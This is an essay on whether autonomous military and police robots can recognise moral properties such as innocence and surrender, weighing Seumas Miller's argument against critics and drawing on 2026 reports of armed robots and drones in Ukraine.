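# Whether autonomous robots can recognise moral properties well enough for military and police roles

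## The robots, the roles and what must be recognised

Military and police robots do work that people would otherwise do, such as carrying supplies, clearing mines, watching a perimeter and, increasingly, firing weapons. Most are remotely controlled. Some can do part of the work alone, and engineers are extending that part to choosing whom or what to attack. Before such a robot takes over a role, someone such as a defence minister, brigade commander or police chief has to decide whether it may. Each decision concerns one robot and one role, because a robot fit to guard an ammunition dump may be unfit to patrol a shopping street.

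These roles require the ability to recognise moral properties, as well as good aim and endurance. A soldier has to tell innocent people from people who are liable to attack, which means they have lost their ordinary claim not to be attacked. A police officer has to tell necessary force from excessive force. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that robots cannot recognise moral properties at all, and much of the dispute about armed robots is about whether he is right and how much it matters.

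No treaty on autonomous weapons makes the decision for these officials. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that United Nations talks ended in November 2026 with a plan for more talks but no firm commitment. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left it unclear whether any future measures would be legally binding.

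### Autonomy and human control

An autonomous robot is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without further human intervention. Miller (2025) similarly defines lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that, once programmed and activated, can locate, identify, track and destroy targets, including people, without further help from an operator. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) points out that a human still has to program the mission, and that the program limits the weapon to a category of target. For example, the programmer of a weapon designed to attack enemy tanks knows that it will go after tanks, but can hardly predict which tank it will attack, where or when. An automated machine responds to its surroundings more rigidly, so its behaviour is easier to predict, though the line between automated and autonomous is blurry.

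Specialists describe human control by the operator's place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself, but a person standing by can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves attacks or stands by to override the machine once it is running.

It is not always clear whether the middle arrangement counts as autonomous. In the policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) reserves "autonomous" for weapons with the human out of the loop, but in a journal article of the same year Miller also applies the term to on-the-loop weapons. The difference matters little for the question of recognition. If the operator of an on-the-loop robot does nothing, the robot fires, so it has to pick out the right target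 before anyone steps in.

"Choosing the target" is ambiguous too. In the policy note, Miller separates choices people make before a mission from those made during it. American officials chose Osama bin Laden as a target before anyone set out to find him. A commander might also program a weapon in advance to attack all enemy combatants in a given area. Both count as prior selection, but the second leaves much more work to the machine. Humans had already judged bin Laden individually, but a commander who targets a whole class has judged nobody in particular, so the machine has to work out who belongs to it.

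### What armed robots do in late 2026

The war in Ukraine shows most fully how robots are used, because both armies use them at scale. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). Units earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission they log, which gives them a reason to log everything, but the growth is too large for this to explain much of it. The vast majority of the missions were supply runs.

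A smaller number involve shooting. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad north of Dobropillya. In November, Russian Telegram channels reported a much bigger attack near Lyman with 28 armed ground robots: two with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with anti-tank weapons and eight carrying explosives to detonate on arrival. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays those figures and the Russian claim to have repelled the attack, but cites only Russian sources for both.

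Humans made the choices in nearly all of this. Farrell (2026) writes in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* that ground robots in Ukraine are "almost never autonomous"; an operator pilots each one, usually over a Starlink satellite link. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, wants his initiative to have a humanoid robot kill an enemy soldier within six months and robots storm a position without infantry within twelve. Even his promotional video shows people controlling the machines from a safe distance, so the plan would remove soldiers from the trench but still rely on their judgement.

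The autonomy that ground robots have gained is in steering. Mukhina's *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian crew built a three-dimensional map of a route from a laser scan and let the robot drive itself along it for almost 20 kilometres, which left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. In late August another unit tested a navigation module called AI KIT on a combat mission whose route took 17 hours. The manufacturer, Tencore, calls this the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles, and the account in Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) is Tencore's own. According to that account, when the robot meets a fallen tree or a wrecked car, it only has to determine whether the object blocks the way, not exactly what it is. A robot that decides whom to shoot would also have to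 identify what it detects.

Aerial drones have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station. They think it then chose its own final target on the approach, from a category of object that its makers had trained it to recognise, such as propane tanks. Until then both armies had used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, to keep a drone on a target that an operator had already picked.

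The investigators have decent physical evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas to receive an operator's signals. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted by radio. Each wreck the Ukrainians showed to reporters contained a small Nvidia computer, and the investigators say they learned from unencrypted code in the Zaporizhzhia drone what kinds of target it was programmed to find. But all of this comes from one side in the war, and the New York Times article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the civilians.

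The three people died when the drone failed to get round a building near the station and blew up there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The immediate fault was therefore in the steering, not in mistaking a student for a soldier. The investigators describe the drone as looking for tanks of gas, and nothing in their description suggests that it checked for people at all. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

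It may not be the first autonomous attack on people. Miller cites a 2021 United Nations report on a Kargu-2 drone that attacked Libyan soldiers in 2020 without human intervention. Ukraine is testing target-selecting systems in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to Fedorov's account in Meduza. Robots that choose their own targets therefore exist, but in small numbers and mostly as experiments, and their best-documented targets so far are objects rather than people.

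### Moral properties

People are harder to identify as targets, because whether someone is a proper target is partly a moral question. A moral property is a feature that bears on how someone ought to be treated or ought to act, such as innocence, cruelty, fairness or liability to attack. Recognising a moral property as such means grasping it as a moral consideration, not just detecting features that happen to accompany it. A colour-blind driver who stops when the top lamp of a traffic light is lit and goes when the bottom one is lit will make no mistakes until the lights are mounted horizontally. A robot that fires at people in a certain uniform, or at people with rifles, would similarly rely on non-moral proxies, which are detectable features that stand in for a moral property.

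Two claims about moral properties recur in the debate. The first, irreducibility, is that they are not identical with non-moral properties and that nobody can define them in non-moral terms. Someone might define cruelty as causing pain, for example, but a dentist causes pain without cruelty, and a family can be cruel to a child by saying nothing. Adding conditions to the definition (pain without consent, pain for no benefit) removes some counterexamples but allows others. Irreducibility implies that no added conditions will ever produce a correct definition. Some philosophers reject irreducibility and hold that moral properties are natural properties described in moral terms.

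The second claim, supervenience, is much less controversial. It holds that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Suppose a teacher keeps two pupils in after school, and one detention is fair and the other unfair. Something else must then differ, such as what the pupils did, what the teacher knew, or how the school treats other children who do the same.

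The two claims are compatible, but they have different implications for machines. If supervenience holds, then wherever an innocent person differs from a liable one, there is some non-moral difference for an observer to find, although it may lie in the past or in someone's intentions, where a camera cannot detect it. If irreducibility holds, no formula captures those differences. Neither claim alone settles whether a machine could track them without a formula.

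### What soldiers and officers must recognise

Three principles govern the use of force in war. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and other protected people, including enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Military necessity requires that force be needed for a legitimate military end. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain.

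The principle of discrimination does not make all civilian deaths wrongful. Leveringhaus sets out the just war theorist Michael Walzer's conditions for harming non-combatants: the attacker must foresee the harm without intending it, not use it as a means to a good effect, keep it proportionate and take due care to avoid it. Someone who bombs a munitions factory and foresees deaths in the houses next door may meet these conditions, but someone who bombs the houses to frighten the enemy into surrender cannot, even if fewer people die.

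The standard for peacetime policing is stricter. Under the Basic Principles on force and firearms, which a United Nations congress adopted in 1990, an officer may shoot at a person chiefly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are not enough. An officer may shoot to kill only when there is no other way to protect life. In policing, proportionality means that force must fit the threat.

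The two standards differ widely. Miller notes that a soldier may ambush and kill enemy combatants who threaten nobody at that moment. A police officer who finds a murderer asleep must make an arrest. In war, whether someone may be killed depends a good deal on whether they are a combatant, whereas in policing it depends almost entirely on what they are about to do. Police officers also have discretion over how, or whether, to apply a rule in a particular case, so they must recognise when not to enforce the law.

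| Role | What the person in it must recognise | Situations that can look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Combatant status | A fighter with a rifle; a farmer with a rifle guarding livestock |
| Soldier | Surrender | A man walking forward to give himself up; a man walking forward to attack |
| Soldier | Incapacity through wounds | A soldier lying still because of an injury; a soldier lying still in ambush |
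| Soldier | Excessive civilian harm | A blast that kills two bystanders and destroys a headquarters; the same blast for one empty lorry |
| Police officer | A real threat | A hand drawing a pistol; a hand drawing a phone |
| Police officer | A less harmful option | A man with a knife in a crowd; a man with a knife alone in a locked room |
| Police officer | Vulnerability | A person who defies an order; a deaf person who never heard it |
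| Police officer | A reason not to enforce | A reckless driver; a parent speeding to hospital with a sick child |

Better sensors would help with some of these rows more than others. A robot with a sharper camera can tell the phone from the pistol, but no camera can show that a number of deaths is excessive, because that depends on the value of the attack.

### Two roles, and the order of the decisions

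Two imagined robots make these demands concrete. The first is a perimeter sentry. It stands at the edge of a military position with cameras, a loudspeaker and a machine gun, and it decides for itself whether to fire at anyone who approaches. Ukrainian troops have come close to using such a sentry. They held a position for 45 days with an armed ground robot, though they controlled it remotely (Amir, 2026, *'Not 300 but almost'*). The difficulty of the sentry's task depends on where it stands. At a trench in an area that civilians left long ago, almost everyone who approaches is an enemy soldier, and the sentry mainly has to recognise when soldiers are surrendering or wounded. Beside a village road, it also has to deal with farmers, children and people who are lost.

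The second is an armed police patrol robot. It moves through a city in peacetime, gives orders and calls for help. It carries an electroshock weapon and a gun, and can decide on its own to use them. Police have begun to arm machines. Oslo's force, for example, is testing drones with electroshock weapons, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Nearly everyone the patrol robot meets is innocent, and many of those who behave oddly will be ill, drunk or frightened.

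Whoever has to approve or refuse either robot does best to take the decisions in order, because an early answer can make later work unnecessary. The first is whether a robot can recognise moral properties at all. If it cannot, the next is whether correct behaviour would be enough without recognition. Anyone who thinks it would not be enough can refuse both robots at that point. Otherwise, they need to know which detectable features could stand in for innocence or surrender, how often a machine relying on those features would be wrong, and whether soldiers do any better. Necessity and proportionality need separate treatment, since they can depend on the course of a whole war and not only on the person targeted. Robots that run on language models may have learned something like moral judgement from text, and its reliability has to be tested. The patrol robot must also show that it can use discretion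 and meet the stricter peacetime standard, which does not apply to the sentry. Any judgement that the machine fails at has to go to a human, and the last decision is whether that human will have the time, information and authority to make it.

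## The argument that robots cannot recognise moral properties

The argument begins with what some roles demand and ends by denying those roles to robots. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, gives the fullest version, which went online in December 2024. Miller writes it as continuous prose, but it breaks down into six steps:

1. Some roles, including those of soldier and police officer, require whoever fills them to recognise moral properties and to act because of them.
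2. Robots respond only to physical features, which sensors can detect and computers can quantify.
3. Moral properties do not reduce to physical features.
4. Robots therefore cannot recognise moral properties and can at best follow non-moral proxies.
5. No non-moral proxy is good enough for these roles.
6. Robots therefore cannot fill these roles.

Step 1 makes two demands. A soldier who comes across a badly wounded enemy must recognise that the enemy is no longer liable to attack, and must hold fire for that reason. If the role really includes the second demand, step 5 is unnecessary, since a robot with a flawless proxy for "wounded" would spare all the right people but never because killing them was wrong. If the role demands only that the right people survive, the whole argument depends on step 5. The decision to approve or refuse a robot would then depend on how good its proxies are, whether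 or not it can recognise moral properties.

Robots could still do many tasks if this conclusion is right. In one of Miller's examples, two robots lift a piano onto a truck, each adjusting to the other's movements. How they do it has no moral significance, and a sensor can check whether the piano is on the truck. Policing is different because the role includes moral rights and duties, such as the right to arrest an offender.

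### How the argument developed

Miller published some of these points in 2015 and set them out in the tenth chapter of *Shooting to Kill* (2016), a book on the use of lethal force by police officers and soldiers. In later work, Miller cites the chapter for the claims that computers can at best follow proxies and that war differs from chess in that a commander has no fixed board, fixed set of pieces or exact rules.

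Miller's lecture slides *Machine Learning, Morality and Law*, which list the chapter as a source, use a spam filter to show how proxies can fail. The filter discards emails that contain "lottery winner", because fraudulent emails have often contained those words. If it can learn, it may find that "Nigeria" also turns up in such emails and add that word to its rule. It never understands what the words mean, and fraudsters who discover the rule can word their emails to avoid it. A weapon's rule about uniforms and rifles has the same weaknesses. Soldiers also use uniforms as a rule of thumb, but they can drop it when the person in the uniform turns out to be a civilian.

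*Machine Learning, Ethics and Law* (Miller, 2019) argues against the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who was trying to design armed robots that would obey the laws of war. The article also raises an objection about data. A machine can learn chess from records of past games because every game follows the same rules. To learn the principle of discrimination, it would need a large record of soldiers keeping and breaking that principle. But past wars differ enormously in their weapons, tactics and aims, and some armies have applied the principle much more diligently than others. Researchers would have to decide which past attacks complied and which physical features to use as proxies, so the machine would inherit their moral judgements. Miller's fallback is that, even if moral properties do reduce to physical ones, nobody has found correlations between the two that are precise and reliable enough to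 write into a rule.

The December 2024 article widened the argument from weapons to roles in general, including the care of infirm people. It says more about what robots lack, and it lists five obstacles to finding proxies that are good enough:

1. Terrorists and spies disguise themselves, are too few for machine learning to find patterns among them, and can change their behaviour once they know which patterns the other side relies on.
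2. People in these roles often face competing moral considerations that no clear rule settles, so they have to use discretion.
3. Discrimination, necessity and proportionality depend on one another, so no proxy can match any one of them by itself.
4. Precise rules suit sharply bounded situations, but considerations from outside the situation, such as another battle or the war as a whole, can override the rule.
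5. Moral principles are general and need adjusting to each setting, as fairness does between a teacher's pupils and a police officer's suspects.

In an October 2025 article on autonomous weapons, Miller added that robots cannot respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and cannot learn morally. On this account, a weapon has no moral discernment for training to improve. If it kills fewer civilians after more training, it has become better at following its proxies, or its programmers have given it better ones.

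The strength of step 5 varies between the versions. The October 2025 article says that in all likelihood no robust correlation exists between moral properties and non-moral proxies, and that nobody has found one despite strenuous efforts. The December 2024 article accepts that the correlation may well be high in a conventional war, where combatants wear uniforms. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "robust" means that the correlation must hold outside such wars. In that case, step 5 is much weaker for a robot used only in conventional wars.

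On Miller's account in the October 2025 article, a machine can be unfit for the role of soldier and still be acceptable as a weapon. Miller would prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop, but thinks that some on-the-loop weapons may be acceptable under restrictive conditions, such as defence against a mass attack by enemy aircraft where no civilians are present.

### What robots lack, according to Miller

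Steps 2 and 3 do not establish step 4 by themselves. Human eyes and ears also respond only to physical features, so if moral properties do not reduce to physical ones, the same reasoning would show that people cannot recognise innocence either. Miller needs a further difference between people and robots, and names consciousness, care and the ability to choose ends.

Miller argues that robots have no consciousness and feel neither pain nor pleasure. They also do not care about anyone or anything, including themselves. Care here means an attitude that combines moral beliefs, intentions and emotions, and that moves someone to act. Using a distinction from Kant, Miller argues that a being without moral emotions might comply with a rule against killing but could not refrain from killing for the sake of the rule. Finally, robots do not choose their ultimate ends. Robots that lift a piano onto a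 truck may select the means, but somebody else decided that the piano should be on the truck.

The point about ends is the least relevant to recognition. A conscript who had no say in starting a war or in how to win it can still recognise a guard's cruelty to a prisoner. Choosing ends matters more for the second demand in step 1, acting because of a moral property. Miller distinguishes aiming at an end from being committed to it as something good in itself. A robot programmed to keep civilian deaths low would aim at that result without being committed to it.

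Consciousness and care are better candidates, but Miller says little about how they are connected with recognition. He gives the point one sentence in the December 2024 article, saying that beings without moral emotions arguably have no capacity for genuinely moral judgements. The article also cites other philosophers, including Robert Sparrow ("Why machines cannot be moral", 2021), for the claim that robots are not moral agents, but it does not discuss their reasons. Nor does it address whether a being without feelings could recognise innocence.

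### Whether recognition needs consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team building a robot to be a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. The team can give the robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as the way pain hurts. The robot would still have access consciousness, meaning that information it holds is available for memory and reasoning. Semler then considers each capacity that moral agency seems to need and asks whether it requires phenomenal consciousness.

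To act intentionally, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and so take a passport to Zurich, without any accompanying feeling. The most popular theories of belief don't require feeling either, since they define a belief by what it represents, the pattern of behaviour it fits, or its causes and effects.

Miller has an answer to the passport example. In the December 2024 article, Miller says that beliefs and intentions are states that their owner could, at least in principle, be conscious of. The traveller's belief meets that condition because the traveller can call it to mind at any moment, but the states of a robot without consciousness might not. The depth of the disagreement depends on what "conscious of" means. If it means that the owner can retrieve the belief and reason about it, a robot with access consciousness could qualify,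 and Semler agrees that moral agents need access consciousness. If it means that the owner could feel something, Miller needs to explain why a belief requires an owner with feelings. Miller probably intends this stronger reading, having contrasted beliefs with merely functional states, but does not provide that explanation in the article.

The dispute over moral concepts bears more directly on whether robots can recognise moral properties. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately, and having a moral concept means being able to use it in the sophisticated ways people do. This plausibly includes telling moral norms from mere conventions. It may also include recombining ideas freely, so that anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute. Pain is the hard case, because a being that has never felt pain doesn't fully understand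 it. But such a being could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

The philosopher Rodogno thinks that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions, and compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of everything she touches. She can sort red things from blue ones, but she misses the connections between colours and moods that depend on how the colours look. Semler replies that she can miss some connections and still have the concept, and that she could also learn that blue calms people, and even why. This reply is convincing about colour, but in the moral case it assumes that a being without emotions could learn enough of the connections from outside. Semler accepts that this may be an open empirical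 question.

Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. In Semler's example, a man can take a quick route home that will injure a bystander or a slow one that will injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his route because of it. Noticing moral relevance is very close to recognising a moral property as such. Semler argues that none of the three parts requires feeling, since a person can learn of an injury by being told and can weigh it coolly. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of a moral reason. Semler answers that people often decide without such a pull, and sometimes have to decide against it.

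Semler tests moral understanding with a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but feels nothing. The zombie harms someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. But the example is limited evidence about robots, because the zombie uses moral concepts as people do only because the philosopher defines it that way. At most it shows that recognition without feeling is a coherent idea, and it leaves open whether anyone could build such a thing. Véliz also suggests that people understand kinds of suffering they have never had because they have felt some pain or pleasure of their own. Semler admits that the other examples cannot rule this out, since the people in them are conscious. Semler also admits that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness.

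Semler claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who insist that consciousness is necessary, and that seems right. Miller argues that robots cannot recognise innocence because they feel nothing, but has not explained why recognising it would require feeling. But Semler does not claim that any existing machine has moral concepts, though some can already use moral words appropriately. Whether language models also have the concepts is partly a question that tests could answer.

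### A substitute for care

Semler responds briefly to the point about care, arguing that a being without feelings could still want other people to be well off. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, proposes "machine guilt", which engineers might build. Human guilt is partly a way of correcting errors. Other people blame someone, the person feels guilty, and the guilt leads them to see similar situations differently afterwards. Machine guilt would be an internal state that corrects errors in the same way without being painful. It would represent that the robot had done wrong and how seriously, and it would make the robot revise its evaluation of the actions open to it.

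The robot would learn its first evaluations from examples. Cogley adapts a proposal by Noah Goodall for self-driving cars, in which people view recordings and simulations of crashes and near misses and score the possible actions by how morally correct they were. A neural network then learns from the scores. A military version would use battlefield recordings. Arkin and colleagues have already built a system in which a simple form of guilt affects how it responds to battlefield information. Cogley expects the resulting abilities to be narrow. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, cannot play chess, and a robot that had learned to sort combatants from non-combatants might similarly be unable to tell a student from a professor.

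A case that Cogley takes from Sparrow's earlier paper "Killer Robots" (2007) shows what machine guilt could and could not do. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If it failed to detect that all of them were surrendering, better sensors might help. If it did detect this but attacked anyway because a fake surrender had recently led to losses among friendly troops, it needs a different kind of correction, in which its commanders blame it and machine guilt lowers its evaluation of such attacks.

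Miller would say that the aircraft has only acquired a new proxy, since bombing people with white flags now scores badly. To answer this, Cogley would have to explain how representing an attack as wrong differs from representing it as low-scoring, which the paper does not do. Cogley calls "machine guilt" a placeholder for whatever mechanism would serve as guilt, and says that robots of this kind are a long way off. Cogley therefore describes what a substitute for guilt would have to do, but does not show that a robot with such a substitute would recognise a moral property.

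### How people recognise moral properties

The difference between people and machines may be smaller than Miller suggests if people also judge from physical cues that an act is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether people can literally see that an act is wrong.

Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, thinks people can perceive moral properties. A dog can see a stabbing but not its wrongness. People see the wrongness by seeing the non-moral features that make the act wrong. Suppose families in equal need are queuing for food, one box each, and a small family gets a larger box than the others. An onlooker sees the people and the boxes, and with this has a felt sense that the distribution is unjust. Audi holds that this sense is part of the perception, not something the onlooker works out from premises. He compares it with seeing that someone is furious by seeing a red face and hearing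 screams, except that the red face is an effect of the anger, while the unequal boxes make the distribution unjust.

Audi thinks that someone can see an injustice without the injustice itself acting on the eye. Colours and shapes mostly cause the perception, as they do when someone recognises a friend at an airport. The onlooker also does not need words for the injustice. Audi thinks that a young child who does not yet have any concept of injustice may be disturbed to see a feverish boy get medicine and an equally feverish girl get none.

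Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, offers a simpler explanation. In the standard example, from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, someone turns a corner and sees hoodlums pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. Harman says that the onlooker does not need to conclude that this is wrong, but can just see it. Väyrynen compares the onlooker with Marie, a trained physicist who looks at a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and "sees" a proton go by. Her training lets her infer the proton from the trail so quickly that she does not notice the inference, but this does not show that protons are visible. Similarly, the onlooker sees the cat burn and already believes that causing pointless suffering is normally wrong. This perception and this belief together trigger a judgement so fast that it feels like sight.

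To test the idea, Väyrynen imagines two witnesses to the burning of the cat. Norma is horrified and knows at once that the burning is bad. Alex cannot feel empathy, but recognises the cat's distress from its cries and movements, knows the relevant moral norms, and works out that the burning is bad. A defender of moral perception could say that Norma perceives the badness and Alex does not. Väyrynen thinks both may have reached this judgement by the same kind of step, and that Norma's is merely quicker and involves her emotions. This explanation uses only emotions and inferences, or similar steps in thought, which everyone already accepts that people have.

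The disagreement is partly about what counts as an inference. Väyrynen counts a step as an inference even if the person takes it without noticing or could not state its premises. Audi replies that people may need background beliefs to have moral concepts at all without basing each moral perception on those beliefs. Väyrynen's account seems preferable because it is simpler. For robots, the choice between the two accounts matters less than it might seem, because both hold that people recognise moral properties by way of non-moral ones.

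### What remains of the contrast with machines

Step 2 therefore does little to distinguish robots from people. A soldier who recognises a surrender has also responded to raised hands and a dropped rifle. Any difference lies in what happens after the sensory input is received.

On Väyrynen's account, people bring moral beliefs to what they see. The onlooker's belief about pointless suffering already has moral content, whereas a rule such as "do not fire at bipeds without weapons" has none. *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (2023) explains why this matters by examining a theory by Jonna Vance and Preston Werner, who think that human attention tends to go to features that matter morally, such as the discomfort of a woman on a subway train. Such attention helps people notice what others overlook. But apart from a few trivial cases, nobody can validly infer a moral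 conclusion from purely non-moral facts, so a person who only noticed things would never reach one. Similarly, a perimeter sentry robot with a perfect detector for white flags and wounds would have all the relevant facts but would not recognise that they counted against firing.

Irreducibility shows that anything which recognises moral properties needs some moral concept or belief, because it cannot assemble one from sensor readings alone, but not that only people can have such concepts. Väyrynen's Alex also raises a difficulty for the view that recognition requires moral emotion, since Alex reaches the right answer without empathy. But Alex is imaginary and conscious, and could still have other emotions, so the case does not show that a machine could do the same.

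The other difference is in how people and robots use proxies. Suppose a farmer walks towards the sentry in an old army coat because the night is cold. A human guard who takes the coat as a sign of a soldier can see that it is a bad sign here, because the guard wants to know whether the man is morally liable to be attacked. A robot whose rule is about coats has nothing else to check the coat against. Miller accepts that robots can learn new correlations that replace old ones. But when a robot learns that army coats are unreliable, it does so because a person recognised that the farmer was innocent and marked his death as an error in the robot's feedback.

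Children also learn from other people's corrections, so dependence on teachers cannot be the whole difference between them and robots. A better test is whether the learner can ever see that its teachers are wrong. *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* gives the example of Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that executions could be justified if they served progress. Then he saw one in Paris and heard the head thump into the box. He already knew that guillotines cut off heads, so he had learned no new non-moral fact that counted against his theory, but he gave it up. Had he merely applied his existing moral beliefs to what he saw, he would have continued to approve of such executions. The article attributes his change of mind to emotion, which it says can give people moral beliefs that contradict the ones they started with.

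This supports Miller's point about emotion better than anything in Miller's own articles. A robot that applied its programmers' principles without any such response would apply the bad ones as faithfully as the good ones. Still, one autobiographical story cannot show that only emotion can correct a moral belief, and people also correct their moral beliefs by argument. Emotions also mislead people. Semler cites Arkin's view that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor frustration.

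How much a robot needs to recognise moral properties depends on its job. A robot sentry at an abandoned trench mostly has to apply undisputed principles, such as the rule against shooting people who surrender, and would seldom need to make the kind of discovery Tolstoy made. It would need to if a commander ordered it to fire on refugees. A human guard given that order might be revolted and refuse.

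### "Constitutively unable"

Miller's articles leave it unclear whether robots' inability to recognise moral properties is permanent. In the December 2024 article, Miller calls robots "constitutively unable" to perform morally significant joint actions because they cannot recognise moral properties. "Constitutively" suggests that the inability comes from what robots are. But Miller also confines the article's analysis to existing robots, because technology is changing fast and no present evidence can confirm or refute claims about future machines. In one sentence, Miller applies the phrase to robots in general or, "if it is insisted", at least to the current and near generations. The article's conclusion repeats the phrase without this qualification.

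Weakening the first claim makes the two consistent. A petrol engine is constitutively unable to run on electricity, but engineers can still build an electric car. In the same sense, today's robots might be unable to recognise innocence because of how engineers now build them. Read this way, Miller's claim is modest and needs checking again with each new generation of robots. Miller was similarly cautious in 2019, and acknowledged that computers had recently beaten human experts at Go and outdone doctors at identifying malignant moles.

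The stronger claim, that no robot could ever recognise moral properties, needs a different argument. The irreducibility of moral properties does not support it, because irreducibility applies equally to people. Robots' lack of consciousness and care could permanently distinguish them from people only if no machine could ever have these traits or recognise moral properties without them. Miller is right that humans and robots are evidently very different kinds of thing, but that does not establish which abilities robots must lack.

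Other philosophers have tried to supply the missing argument. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, so nobody can program moral judgement into a machine. Cogley thinks this neglects machine learning, because a neural network learns patterns from examples instead of following a list of rules. Semler similarly argues that the difficulty of writing rules affects only one way of programming machines. Miller could answer that a learned pattern is still a proxy, but would then have to explain why people, who also learn from examples, acquire moral concepts and not proxies. The only explanation offered so far is that robots lack consciousness and care, which returns the argument to the point Semler challenged.

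The modest claim is enough for an official deciding about a robot today. Semler and Cogley are the critics most open to machine morality, and neither claims that any existing robot has it. The official can reasonably assume that the sentry and the patrol robot do not recognise moral properties, and require anyone selling them to show otherwise. The official should not make the same assumption when planning to buy robots that do not exist yet.

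## Whether correct behaviour is enough without moral recognition

Suppose the perimeter sentry never makes a mistake. It fires only at legitimate targets and spares farmers, children, the wounded and anyone trying to surrender. It does this by following non-moral proxies that happen never to fail, without grasping that killing a farmer would be wrong. No such robot exists, but imagining one helps distinguish the worry that robots will kill the wrong people from the worry that something is wrong with letting a robot kill people at all, however well it chooses them.

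An official who has only the first worry can study the robot's error rate and ignore what it understands. Some critics think a low error rate would not be enough. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that machines must not start using lethal force without direct human supervision, even if they do it measurably better than people.

### What a flawless robot would offer

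People whom a human guard would have shot by mistake have the most to gain from a robot sentry that behaves correctly. A farmer who walks past at dusk has a strong interest in the sentry holding its fire and hardly any in why it does so. Enemy soldiers would gain too. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Skerker, Purves and Jenkins object to autonomous weapons but grant that a robot which reliably recognised surrender would give its targets more assurance of surviving if they gave up.

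*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the Blog of the APA, argues that a state must not expose its own troops to unnecessary moral, psychological or lethal risk. Autonomous weapons would lower all three risks and, according to the post, would do so more than any other feasible option. The post concludes that states are obliged to use such weapons once the weapons obey the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled drone does.

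Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that it is not enough for a robot to match the average soldier. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. People should comply perfectly with the rule against killing civilians, even though they seldom do. Sparrow argues that deploying a machine that will predictably fall short makes sense only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters. A flawless robot sentry would meet the standard of perfect compliance, so anyone who still objects to it needs a different reason.

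*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that defences of autonomous weapons rely on an idealised picture of how they would work in war, and that systematic killing degrades both the targets and the people who do it. The first point is a fair warning against buying a robot on the basis of a thought experiment. But the idealisation is useful here, because assuming that the robot makes no mistakes shows how much moral recognition matters apart from preventing them.

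### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser doubt that anyone can program moral judgement into a machine, but in 2015 they also gave an argument against autonomous weapons that would hold even if somebody could. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who takes no pleasure in hurting people but never sees the harm an act would do as a reason against it. When a neighbouring state invades his country, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers, obeying the rules of discrimination and proportionality throughout. They also imagine a racist soldier who fights in a just war and obeys the same rules, but kills out of hatred.

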